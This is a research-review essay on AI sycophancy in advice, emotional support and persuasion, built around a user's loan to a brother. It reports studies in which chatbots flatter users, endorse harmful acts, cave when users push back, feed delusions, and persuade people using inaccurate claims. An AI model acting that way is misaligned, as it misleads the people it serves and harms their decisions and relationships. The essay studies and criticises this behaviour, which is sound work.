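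The runs with no stated value show which users get a distorted answer. In this example both do, although the one who puts independence first does hear about the $5,000. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses a similar control to test how models discuss international conflicts, changing the user's nationality while keeping the facts the same. It also allows for a model that shifts *against* the user's country, as a contrarian assistant might shift against the user's values.

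The tester needs many runs because an assistant's answers to the same message vary. Suppose individual estimates of default typically differ from their average by 10 points. The difference between two averages of 100 runs then has a standard error of 10 × √(2/100), or about 1.4 points, so chance could explain a one-point gap but not a 27-point gap.

A user's values can be evidence about the facts. People who put family first may have brothers who feel the same way and work harder to repay them, or brothers who have learnt that they don't have to. The message should therefore include the brother's debts and record, so that the user's values add little evidence. If the assistant's estimate still changes with the user's values, the assistant should be able to give a reason that the user could check.

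The tester should also vary how the message expresses each value, since a few loaded words can change an answer. Repeating the test with the value stored in the assistant's memory instead of the message would be worthwhile too, because memory profiles had large effects on some models.

An assistant can pass this test and still give bad advice. If it told everyone that the brother had a 10% chance of defaulting, its estimates would be consistent but possibly far too low. To check their accuracy, the tester needs cases with known outcomes, such as old loans that borrowers have repaid or defaulted on. The estimates should also change when the facts do, so the tester should sometimes double the brother's debts and check that the estimated chance of default rises.

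The test doesn't work as it stands for the user's last question, whether family should come first, because that question involves no default rate to hold constant. The closest substitute is to swap the people instead of the values. Suppose the user had refused the loan and the two had quarrelled. The tester could ask the assistant who was in the wrong, once as the user and once as the brother. If the assistant tells each of them only that they did nothing wrong, both answers may be true. But if it also blames the other brother each time, it has flattered at least one of them.

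## Advice: what agreement and challenge do to decisions

Suppose the user refuses the loan in a two-line text message, and the brother stops speaking to them. The user asks an assistant whether they did anything wrong. If it says no, will the user be less likely to apologise? Myra Cheng and colleagues examined questions like this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026.

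### Eleven models and a human baseline

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three collections of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or a professional columnist
- 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong
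- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

A language model sorted the replies to the advice requests and the harmful acts into those that affirmed the user's action, those that didn't and those that took no clear stand. The researchers dropped the last group and calculated the share of the rest that affirmed the action. On the advice requests, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94%, according to tables in an earlier version of the paper. The models also found the writer not at fault in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

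The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is a relative difference, though it is easy to misread as a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, models affirmed users about 87% of the time on average, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high.

These rates exclude between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the advice requests, and 69% of the human ones, because annotators couldn't reliably agree about replies that took no explicit stand. When the researchers counted every reply, nine of the 11 models still explicitly affirmed users more often than people did, but two did so less often.

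Another weakness is that the human answers came mostly from Reddit, where people like to argue. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* and offer a fairer comparison. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and had them discuss how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity, in a live chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. The chatbot affirmed the person's plan in 87% of its chats and the human advisers did so in 47% of theirs, so the gap doesn't come only from using Reddit answers.

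### Three experiments on conflict

In Cheng and colleagues' first two experiments, 1,605 people each imagined themselves as the writer in one of four Reddit disputes. In all four, the forum had decided against the writer. Participants then read a reply that either defended or criticised their actions. One experiment also varied the reply's tone (friendly or machine-like), and the other varied its stated source (a person or an AI). In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o.

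Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on a seven-point scale, when the assistant agreed:

| | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
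| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The people who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one.

Neither a friendly tone nor labelling the adviser as human detectably changed these effects. Agreement had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, which is unfortunate because about as many people praised the agreeing assistant's objectivity as the critical one's. Participants also rated the quality of the agreeing assistant's replies 9–15% higher, trusted it about 6–9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

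### Agreement compared with condemnation

The results depend heavily on the comparison condition. In the live chats, the researchers told the other assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though politely. If the user had described the text message to the brother, one assistant would have called it justified and the other wrong. Neither would have said that refusing the loan was reasonable but doing it in two lines was unkind.

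The experiments show that an assistant's verdict on a conflict can influence how people see it. They don't show how much of the gap arose because agreement made people surer of themselves and how much because condemnation made them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. We also don't know who had behaved badly in the real conflicts, because the researchers chose ambiguous ones, and someone who apologises for something that wasn't their fault hasn't clearly made a better decision.

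Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. They mainly studied how weeks of sycophancy affect people's satisfaction with human company, but in one experiment 1,099 people had a single conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant about a conflict. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the other person or considered that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both results may be right. Still, condemnation may account for a good part of the gap they found.

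Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, often because it understood them best. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Agreeable advice compared with none

Many users who consult an agreeable assistant would otherwise have decided alone. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether they would be better off deciding alone. They gave 1,510 Americans a selection from 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to send a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first spent a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident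 in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and it raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push people further the way they already leaned. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but it didn't widen the gap compared with no chatbot. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that they like agreement only up to a point.

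Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because it supplied information along with the flattery. Even if 62% of its points favour lending, the user also sees the 38% that don't, all of which they might have missed when thinking alone. This is mildly reassuring about the loan, but the participants were mostly deciding about a few dollars, not about lending to a brother who was waiting for an answer. And when the right choice depends on what someone values, moving closer to people who lean the other way isn't an improvement in itself.

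Maier and colleagues found no clear effect on behaviour. People who talked to the chatbot decided to donate an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a person and £30.40 for those who talked to nobody. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of challenge, because both kinds of chat contained almost no outright challenges.

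When the researchers asked the chatbot the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the chatbot accommodated the person's perspective. The average doesn't show whether it was respecting donors' own priorities or being sycophantic.

### When people argue with Claude

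Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 real conversations, rather than experiments, in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations and personal finance 11%, and a loan to a brother involves both. The study found sycophancy in a quarter of the conversations about relationships.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and in 9% of those where they didn't. People pushed back most often about relationships. A common failure was agreeing outright that someone else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. We can't be sure that pushback caused the difference, because people may argue most about disputes that any adviser would find hard.

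Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that included similar pushback. It tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved on other topics too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. Sonnet 4.6 wavered when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

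Anthropic can't say how much of this improvement came from the new training, since much else changed between the models. It also doesn't know what people did after they closed the chat.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two or three weeks later, about 75% said they had followed its advice, and the rate was still above 60% when the stakes were high. But about 60% of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies also said they had followed its advice, and some people in both groups may have done what they were going to do anyway. The advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over talking about hobbies.

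### What disagreement does

Disagreement from an AI can change a person's decision. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people made a diagnosis and then heard an AI's recommendation. They changed their answer in 45.7% of the trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. After a contradiction they took 6.0 seconds on average to decide, which is hardly long enough to work out who was right. After a confirmation they took 2.7 seconds.

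Changing a decision in response to an objection improves it only if the objection is sound. In Bo and colleagues' programming experiment, the corrective chatbot helped students far more than the sycophantic one, but its corrections were right. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which an AI devil's advocate led groups to examine information more carefully and, under certain conditions, to predict risks better. Researchers could check the answers in both tasks. The brother's finances can also be checked, but what the user owes him can't be.

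People can also trust an assistant somewhat less when it opposes their views. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 4.56 for a chatbot that opposed people's views, 5.17 for one that reinforced them and 5.49 for a balanced one. Some people praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning, but one found it "rigid and pushy".

### How far unwelcome advice moves people

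In a typical experiment on advice, people estimate a quantity, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final answer. Researchers measure how far the answer has moved towards the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

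Suppose the user thinks the brother has a 90% chance of repaying, and the assistant estimates 60%. If the user moved 37% of the way toward the assistant's estimate, they would put the chance at about 79%. They would then expect to lose about $4,200, while the assistant's estimate implies an expected loss of $8,000.

Yaniv found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion, and that more knowledgeable people discount it more. Both findings suggest that users will discount an assistant's advice when it disagrees with them about someone they know well, such as a brother. A developer might be tempted to have the assistant give an estimate closer to the user's, such as 75%, instead of its actual estimate, so that the user keeps listening.

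Softening the figure would be dishonest, and it probably wouldn't work either. According to *Effects of Distance between Initial Estimates and Advice on Advice Utilization*, distant advice still moves people further in absolute terms. A user who starts at 90% would move 7.5 points if they gave the honest figure of 60% a weight of only 25%, but about 5.5 points if they gave the softened figure of 75% a weight of 37%.

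The same paper found that people often keep their original estimate when the advice is close to it, and treat the advice as confirmation. That is sensible if the adviser reached the estimate independently. But if an assistant says 90% because the user said 90%, the user becomes more confident without learning anything.

People with several advisers tend to ignore the opinions furthest from their own, according to earlier research the paper reviews. An assistant's warning is therefore easiest to dismiss when the brother, an aunt and a cousin have all told the user to lend.

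These experiments are mostly about numerical estimates, and family advice may work differently. Reasons seem to matter at least on moral questions. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor. An assistant that only says "I'd advise against it" is likely to influence the user less than one that also mentions the $5,000.

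### Four grounds for disagreeing about the loan

None of these trials shows that people decide better when an assistant simply disagrees more often, so the assistant needs a reason to disagree. The clearest reason is that the user has a fact wrong. Suppose the user says, "We'll sign a contract, so I can't lose the money." The assistant might answer, "A contract would let you sue him, but if he can't pay, you could still lose the whole $20,000." A claim like "He'd never let me down" may be right, so the assistant should be gentler and ask what the user is basing it on.

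The loan may also conflict with something else the user cares about. The assistant might say, "In May you told me this money was for your daughter's first year of college. If he hadn't repaid you by the time she starts, how would you pay for it?" This works best as a question, because plans change and the user may have a good answer, such as a scholarship. If the assistant went on to argue that security matters more than family, it would be trying to change the user's values, which needs a stronger justification.

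Serious harm to the user is harder to judge, because adults may take risks with their own money and an overcautious assistant can call almost any risk serious. Losing $20,000 would be painful for someone with a secure salary, but someone else could lose their home as a result, so the assistant should base its warning on the user's circumstances. If the user has just lost their job and pays $1,800 a month in rent, it might say, "I'd advise against this. With no salary, $5,000 covers less than three months' rent, and that's before food." If the user still wants to go ahead, the assistant can suggest lending the money in instalments.

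The user's right to take risks doesn't extend to other people's money. Suppose half the savings belong to the user's spouse, who hasn't heard about the loan. The assistant might say, "Half of this is your spouse's money, so I don't think you should lend it until they've agreed. I can help you work out how to bring it up."

People outside the conversation are easy to forget. The sycophantic assistant in Cheng and colleagues' live chats mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. But an assistant that has heard only one side of a quarrel shouldn't rule in favor of the absent person either. It might tell the user who refused by text, "Saying no was reasonable. I've only heard your side, but a two-line message may have hurt him more than the refusal did."

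Sometimes none of these grounds applies. The user may have a steady job and no dependants, may have seen the brother's accounts, and may prefer losing the money to turning him away. The assistant can then agree: "You know what you could lose and you can afford it, so I think lending him the money is reasonable."

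## Emotional support: accepting feelings without endorsing judgements

Some months after lending the $20,000, the user writes: "He's missed three payments and he won't answer my calls. I feel so betrayed. He's a user, he always has been, and I'm done with him." The user hasn't asked for anything. Advice about the money can wait, but the assistant still has to decide how much of the message to agree with.

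The user is the best authority on how they feel, so the assistant can accept the hurt without investigating. The user's word isn't enough to establish that the brother uses people, because the assistant has heard only one side and doesn't know why he stopped paying. The decision to be "done with him" would need even more support, since many people stay in touch with relatives who owe them money.

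Feelings can't be completely separated from judgements. To feel betrayed is partly to believe that somebody broke your trust, and that belief can be false. If a user feels betrayed by a brother who turns out to have spent the last three months in hospital, the hurt was real but the brother didn't betray anyone. An assistant can accept the feeling by saying "You feel betrayed, and I'm not surprised", but if it says "He betrayed you", it is judging a man it has never heard from.

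### Empathy and its imitation

Communication researchers make a similar distinction between empathy and flattery. Du and colleagues describe empathy as taking another person's perspective and responding to their feelings, and sycophancy as a superficial imitation that echoes the emotion to please. Between people, the difference is largely in the aim, but software has no such aim, so the distinction has to depend on what the reply asserts.

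Their category of affective sycophancy covers replies that escalate indignation, affirm despair or offer reassurance that entrenches a harmful feeling. The category is useful but seems a little too wide. Telling the user who was furious with a colleague that anyone would feel the same may be true, and it often comforts people. The assistant judges the colleague only in its other remark, that the user was right to be so angry.

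Du and colleagues cite research on human conversations in which messages relieved distress better when they fitted the person's own feelings and situation. They suspect that this kind of personal detail does harm when an AI is sycophantic, because it makes undeserved agreement more convincing. They haven't tested this, but it is plausible. A user told "You've always been the giver and he's always been the taker" would feel deeply understood, even though the assistant might have based the remark on two earlier chats about money.

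### Acceptance in therapy

Psychotherapists have worked on this problem for much longer than AI developers have. The psychologist Carl Rogers held that clients change when the therapist is genuine and warm, understands them accurately and shows "unconditional positive regard", which means valuing them whatever they reveal. A therapist can do this and still think some of a client's opinions are wrong.

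Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing, builds on Rogers's work. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a guide from the US government's agency for addiction and mental health, explains how a counsellor can accept clients without agreeing with everything they say. The main technique is reflective listening, in which the counsellor guesses what the client means, offers the guess as a statement, waits to see whether the client accepts it, and tries another if not. For example, if a client says they drink because they are lonely, the counsellor might say, "You drink because it is hard for you to make friends."

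If someone says of their brother, "He's a user," an assistant could respond, "You've started to wonder whether he ever meant to pay you back." The person might say yes, or might say, "No, it's that he won't even call me." The assistant would then have learnt that the silence hurts more than the money, without having agreed that the brother is a user. Macmillan's *Humanistic Therapies*, a textbook chapter, also recommends summarising what someone has said instead of telling them "I know how you feel". This is especially good advice for software, since people may reasonably doubt that it knows how they feel.

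SAMHSA also distinguishes affirming clients from praising them. It advises counsellors to name something the client did, preferably in a sentence that starts with "you", and to avoid remarks like "I am proud of you", which shift attention to the counsellor. "You came through for him when he asked" is an affirmation that the user can check against the facts, while "You're an amazing sibling" is praise.

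Addiction counsellors used to favour confrontation. Miller, in *The Power of Acceptance*, recalls American programmes that made patients wear a toilet seat around their heads for several days, and says good science never supported confrontation. He helped develop motivational interviewing, so he isn't neutral, but his method has a much better record. SAMHSA cites an analysis of more than 200 randomised trials that found it effective for substance use disorders. Counsellors can evidently help people change without arguing with them or endorsing what they say.

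Motivational interviewing isn't neutral, though. Rogers conceded that no therapist can be totally nondirective, and this method is more directive than his. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, identify a technical component as well as one based on empathy. Counsellors draw out and reinforce what clients say in favour of changing, and try not to reinforce arguments for staying the same. This is easy to defend when a client wants to drink less, but the user hasn't set a goal for their relationship with the brother. If an assistant responded warmly to every kind word about him and ignored the angry ones, it would be steering the user towards a reconciliation while appearing only to listen. A fairer reflection would include both sides: "You're furious with him, and you keep checking whether he's called."

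### Therapists' values and their clients'

According to Macmillan's *Culture and Values in Psychotherapy*, clients tend to adopt their therapists' values. This seems to happen even when therapists keep quiet about them. The chapter also describes an experiment in which Asian-American clients perceived more empathy and felt a stronger alliance when their counsellor shared their cultural values than when the counsellor didn't. By analogy, a user who puts family first may feel better understood by an assistant that does too, but that doesn't mean the user will recover any faster.

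Cheloha (1985), in *The Relationship Between Client-Therapist Mental Health Value Similarity And Psychotherapy Outcome*, also looked at improvement. Sixty outpatients and their 28 therapists in North Dakota and Texas completed a questionnaire about what counts as good mental health, with eight scales on topics such as self-acceptance, achievement and religion. Clients and therapists rated the clients' symptoms, problems and mood before and after therapy, which lasted an average of 11.4 sessions. Similarity on some values was associated with improvement on some measures, but so was dissimilarity on other values.

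This is weak evidence for any rule about sharing a client's values. Eight scales and, say, five measures of improvement would make 40 comparisons, about two of which would look significant by chance. Some of the ratings came from therapists, who may be inclined to think that a client who now agrees with them has improved. Cheloha also measured similarity before therapy began, so the result can't show whether clients improve when their values move towards the therapist's.

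The review *Values in Psychotherapy* reports that good outcomes are associated with therapists and clients having similar but not identical values. Perhaps shared values help a therapist understand a client, while some differences allow the therapist to offer another perspective. But the association could also arise if clients stay longer with therapists who resemble them.

Family obligation can be particularly hard for therapists to handle. In *Cultural suitability of schema therapy*, a qualitative study of clinicians' views, one clinician says she values independence and struggles most with clients who see looking after their family as their role in life. She tries not to rescue these clients or challenge them too directly. Another has the opposite worry, that her respect for clients' parents makes her too cautious to use a technique that might help. These clinicians' accounts of their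 own work don't show which approach serves clients better.

Several language models lean towards independence, so an assistant may be in the first clinician's position but, unlike her, be unaware of it. It might take "I'm done with him" to mean the user has finally set a healthy boundary, and congratulate them. But this user has said for months that family comes first, and may be horrified by the congratulations a week later.

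The psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin offers a better standard in an essay in The Focusing Institute's online library. He discusses a student who decides during therapy to leave school. Whether the decision is right depends on whether the student chose freely after working through their feelings or was running away from difficulties they hadn't examined, not on the therapist's opinion of higher education. By this standard, an assistant doesn't need a view on whether the user should stay in touch with the brother, but it should care whether the user is deciding just minutes after failing to reach him by phone again.

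### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Between January and April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues tested what happens when people take personal troubles to an assistant that agrees with them. They built all their assistants from the same version of GPT-4o and varied its instructions.

In one study, 228 people first said what they would want from a conversation about a personal situation. They rated understanding and validation as more important to get from someone close to them than from an AI, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations, but wanted practical information about equally from both. Another 391 people then discussed a situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for understanding and 0.73 higher for validation, but no better for information. So the sycophantic assistant mainly supplied the understanding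 and validation that people usually want from friends and family.

In a third experiment, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally confide in, and talked to one of the two assistants. They then predicted how a conversation with that person about the same situation would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need 0.18 standard deviations more effort to make themselves understood. They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the situation enough. Both effects were small and followed a single conversation. The researchers asked only for predictions, so the real conversations may have gone well.

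The longest experiment lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people. Some used no assistant. The rest had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant that kept no memory between conversations. They chose from 16 topics, mostly actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

At the end of the study, people with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by them. But the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood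 by the assistant as by other people. The difference was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the assistant as to the people close to them.

Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because the assistant seemed almost as understanding as their friends and family, who take more effort to talk to. Their statistics fit this explanation, but participants rated both their own satisfaction and how understanding the assistant was, so unhappiness with friends could also have made the assistant seem more understanding by comparison. The satisfaction result was also exploratory. The effects were no larger among people with weak social ties, so the concern isn't limited to lonely users.

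How this applies to the user with the brother depends heavily on how the researchers made the neutral assistant. A second step rewrote its replies to remove any validating or affirming language. That step may have removed "that sounds painful" along with "you were right", even though every assistant had the same instructions on tone. So we can't tell from the experiments what three weeks with a sympathetic assistant that withheld judgement would do. Because most friends and relatives don't answer at 2 a.m., they might seem slow and clumsy compared with that assistant too.

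People did feel better after talking to the sycophantic assistant, and comfort is worth something even if it doesn't last. But over the three weeks, their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of people who used the neutral or challenging assistant.

### When the belief itself is dangerous

Suppose the user later writes that their brother and mother have been planning this for years and are now reading everything the user types. An assistant that treats validation as kindness might reply that the user is right to trust their instincts.

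Du and colleagues mention cases that people have labelled "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with chatbots led users into delusions. One app developer came to believe they were living inside an AI simulation. Ibrahim and colleagues point to lawsuits and press reports about suicidal teenagers who had confided in chatbots. These cases are alarming, but they can't show how often such things happen or what the same people would have done without a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a newspaper report about one teenager to support their claim that sycophantic AI has made people more likely to harm themselves.

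There are still good reasons to expect problems. Du and colleagues point out that people usually talk to an assistant alone, so nobody else is there to show surprise. A relative hearing the same story would probably interrupt. Agreement can also build up over many turns, with each reply going slightly further than the last, and a model that first expresses doubt may agree once the user pushes back.

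An assistant that separates the feeling from the judgement can say, "That sounds frightening, and I'm sorry you're going through it. I don't see anything here that shows they're reading your messages. Is there someone you trust who could be with you tonight?" The fear is real, so the assistant can respond to it honestly. It states its doubt once and doesn't try to win an argument. If the belief persists, the user needs a doctor more than further debate.

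If a user in despair says that nobody would miss them, the assistant can accept how much pain they are in, but it must not agree that things are hopeless. Without waiting for the user's mood to improve, it should ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide and help them reach a crisis line or someone nearby.

### Comfort first, challenge later

In less urgent cases, the assistant can comfort the user now and question their judgement later, which is a natural compromise. Some evidence supports this order, though most of it concerns people helping each other.

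Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the myth of venting*, showed people a distressing film and then had them talk to a listener. When the listener responded with empathy, people felt closer to the listener, less lonely and somewhat better. But they recovered from the film's emotional impact only when the listener prompted them to think about it differently. *Sense or sensibility?* makes the same distinction between comfort, which relieves distress for a while, and rethinking, which may help more in the long run. Its pilot study confirmed that people can reliably tell the two kinds of support apart.

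This seems to favour challenging the user straight away, but people may not be ready for it. According to *Psychosocial consequences of sharing emotions*, people who have just had an emotional experience tend to stand by their first interpretation and don't feel ready to see it another way. That is also when they talk about it most. The user who has just rung the brother for the fifth time wants to tell somebody now, but will be better able to consider his side next week.

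Studies of advice also suggest that comfort should come first. In *When Should Advice Be Given?*, 572 Americans and 540 people in mainland China read a scenario in which a friend gave them advice. Both groups judged the advice better, and were more likely to follow it, when the friend offered emotional support, then asked about the problem, and only then gave advice. In *The influence of emotional support quality on advice evaluation*, 228 people discussed a real, current problem with a friend. The better the friend's emotional support, the more polite and useful the advice seemed to them. However, this second result may only reflect that friends who comfort well also give better advice.

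Neither advice study tested a challenge to someone's view of a person they love. Practical advice such as "Try calling your brother at work" is much easier to hear than "You may be wrong about him". The film study didn't test this either, because its viewers had no personal relationship with anyone in the film. Comforting people first and challenging them later is therefore a plausible approach, but most of the evidence for it is indirect.

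The compromise also depends on the user hearing the assistant's doubts later. Ibrahim and colleagues found that agreement left people feeling they had already talked enough, so a user who gets a warm, agreeable reply may close the chat and never hear those doubts. Because the assistant can't count on a second conversation, it can postpone its doubts about the user's judgement but shouldn't endorse that judgement.

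A question can partly serve the purpose of a challenge without hurting the user. Du and colleagues propose that a sycophantic reply does less harm when the assistant also asks the user to explain or consider alternatives, for example "Could there be another explanation?" They haven't tested this either. To someone in tears, that question may sound like a defence of the brother. The assistant could ask for much the same information more gently with "Do you know what's going on with him?"

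Sometimes the assistant needs to challenge a judgement right away. If the user is about to send their brother a message saying "You're dead to me", the assistant should suggest leaving it until morning. Waiting a night does very little harm, and the brother won't forget the message once he has read it.

### Does any disagreement feel like rejection?

Some people will object that someone in distress won't appreciate these distinctions. Someone who calls their brother "a user" and hears "you feel used" may notice at once that the assistant hasn't agreed. Friends usually take your side in a quarrel, and one who avoids doing so can seem cold, or even secretly on the brother's side. An accurate response doesn't help much if the user leaves feeling judged.

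This objection is serious and partly right. People often feel dismissed when someone offers another point of view before anyone has acknowledged how they feel. SAMHSA warns that arguing with clients creates discord and can push them to defend the position the counsellor wants them to give up. The user would be right to be irritated if an assistant replied, "To be fair to him, we don't know his circumstances."

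But the objection supports tact and good timing more than agreement. The assistant can take the user's side in the sense of caring what happens to them, and most hurt people don't demand a ruling on the other person's character before they will accept sympathy. In the three-week experiment, people with the challenging assistant did not drop out significantly more often than the others. If disagreement regularly felt like rejection, more of them might have left. (They were earning a bonus for staying, and many were discussing everyday dilemmas rather than fresh injuries, so this is only mild reassurance.)

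Agreement can also isolate people. If the assistant agrees that the user's brother is a bad man and the user later makes up with him, the user may be embarrassed to mention him again. If the assistant doesn't judge the brother, the user can more easily come back and describe him differently.

### Two replies about the missed payments

An assistant that endorses everything might answer, "You have every right to be furious. He used you, and now he's shown you who he really is. You gave him everything and got nothing back. You deserve better, so cut him off and don't feel guilty."

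The user may well love this reply, but the assistant doesn't know whether the brother used them, and it has turned an angry remark into a recommendation. If the brother calls tomorrow to say he lost his job and was too ashamed to pick up the phone, the user will have to either forget what the assistant said or defend it.

A better reply would be, "I'm so sorry. You helped him because he's your brother, and now he's missed three payments and won't pick up. Of course that hurts. You don't have to decide tonight what to think of him or what to do. What hurts more, the money or not hearing from him?"

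This reply is just as warm, but it relies only on what the user has said and doesn't promise that the brother will pay. If the user asks, "So you agree he's a user?", the assistant should answer directly: "I don't know. He's let you down, but I don't know why he stopped paying." Some users will find that disappointing, though others may start to talk about how they had hoped to hear from him.

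## Persuasion: whose values an assistant that disagrees promotes

A year after the loan, the brother is still behind on his payments, and the user writes, "I've put family first all my life. Should it come first at all?" Until now the assistant could take the user's value as given and question only what followed from it. If it now argues for independence and the user comes to agree, the user will be living by a priority that came partly from a company's training process. How much this matters depends on how easily a conversation with an AI can change someone's mind, and most of the evidence on that comes from politics.

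### How far a conversation can move people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers gave each model a position on one of 707 issues and told it to persuade the person to agree. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A typical combination of model and instructions moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

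Models did best when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. That instruction moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. But accuracy suffered. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% under the instruction to use information and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination would move people 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors themselves may not have persuaded anyone, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. (That instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, though, so this is a weak test.)

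People's choice of candidate is harder to shift. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The AI moved them 2–3 points out of 100 towards its candidate, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which fewer people presumably had firm opinions.

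*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. Leading models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

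When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation probably won't change someone's outlook for good. But the user has been talking to the assistant for a year, and the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

### Moving people's moral principles

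These experiments measured opinions, which can change while a person's values stay the same. For example, someone may turn against a new airport after learning how loud it would be, while still caring about the same things.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring values. They had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with one of two assistants built on GPT-4o. One reasoned from rules that nobody may break (deontology), and the other favored whatever produces the most wellbeing overall (utilitarianism). Two weeks after the discussion, the participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

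The researchers scored the two inclinations separately using process dissociation, which compares dilemmas in which harming someone would bring about a greater good with dilemmas in which it wouldn't. Suppose a person rejects the harm in 90% of cases without a greater good and 60% of cases with one. The difference, 0.3, is their utilitarian score, which measures how much consequences change their answer. Their deontological score is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86, which estimates how often they reject harm when consequences don't decide their answer.

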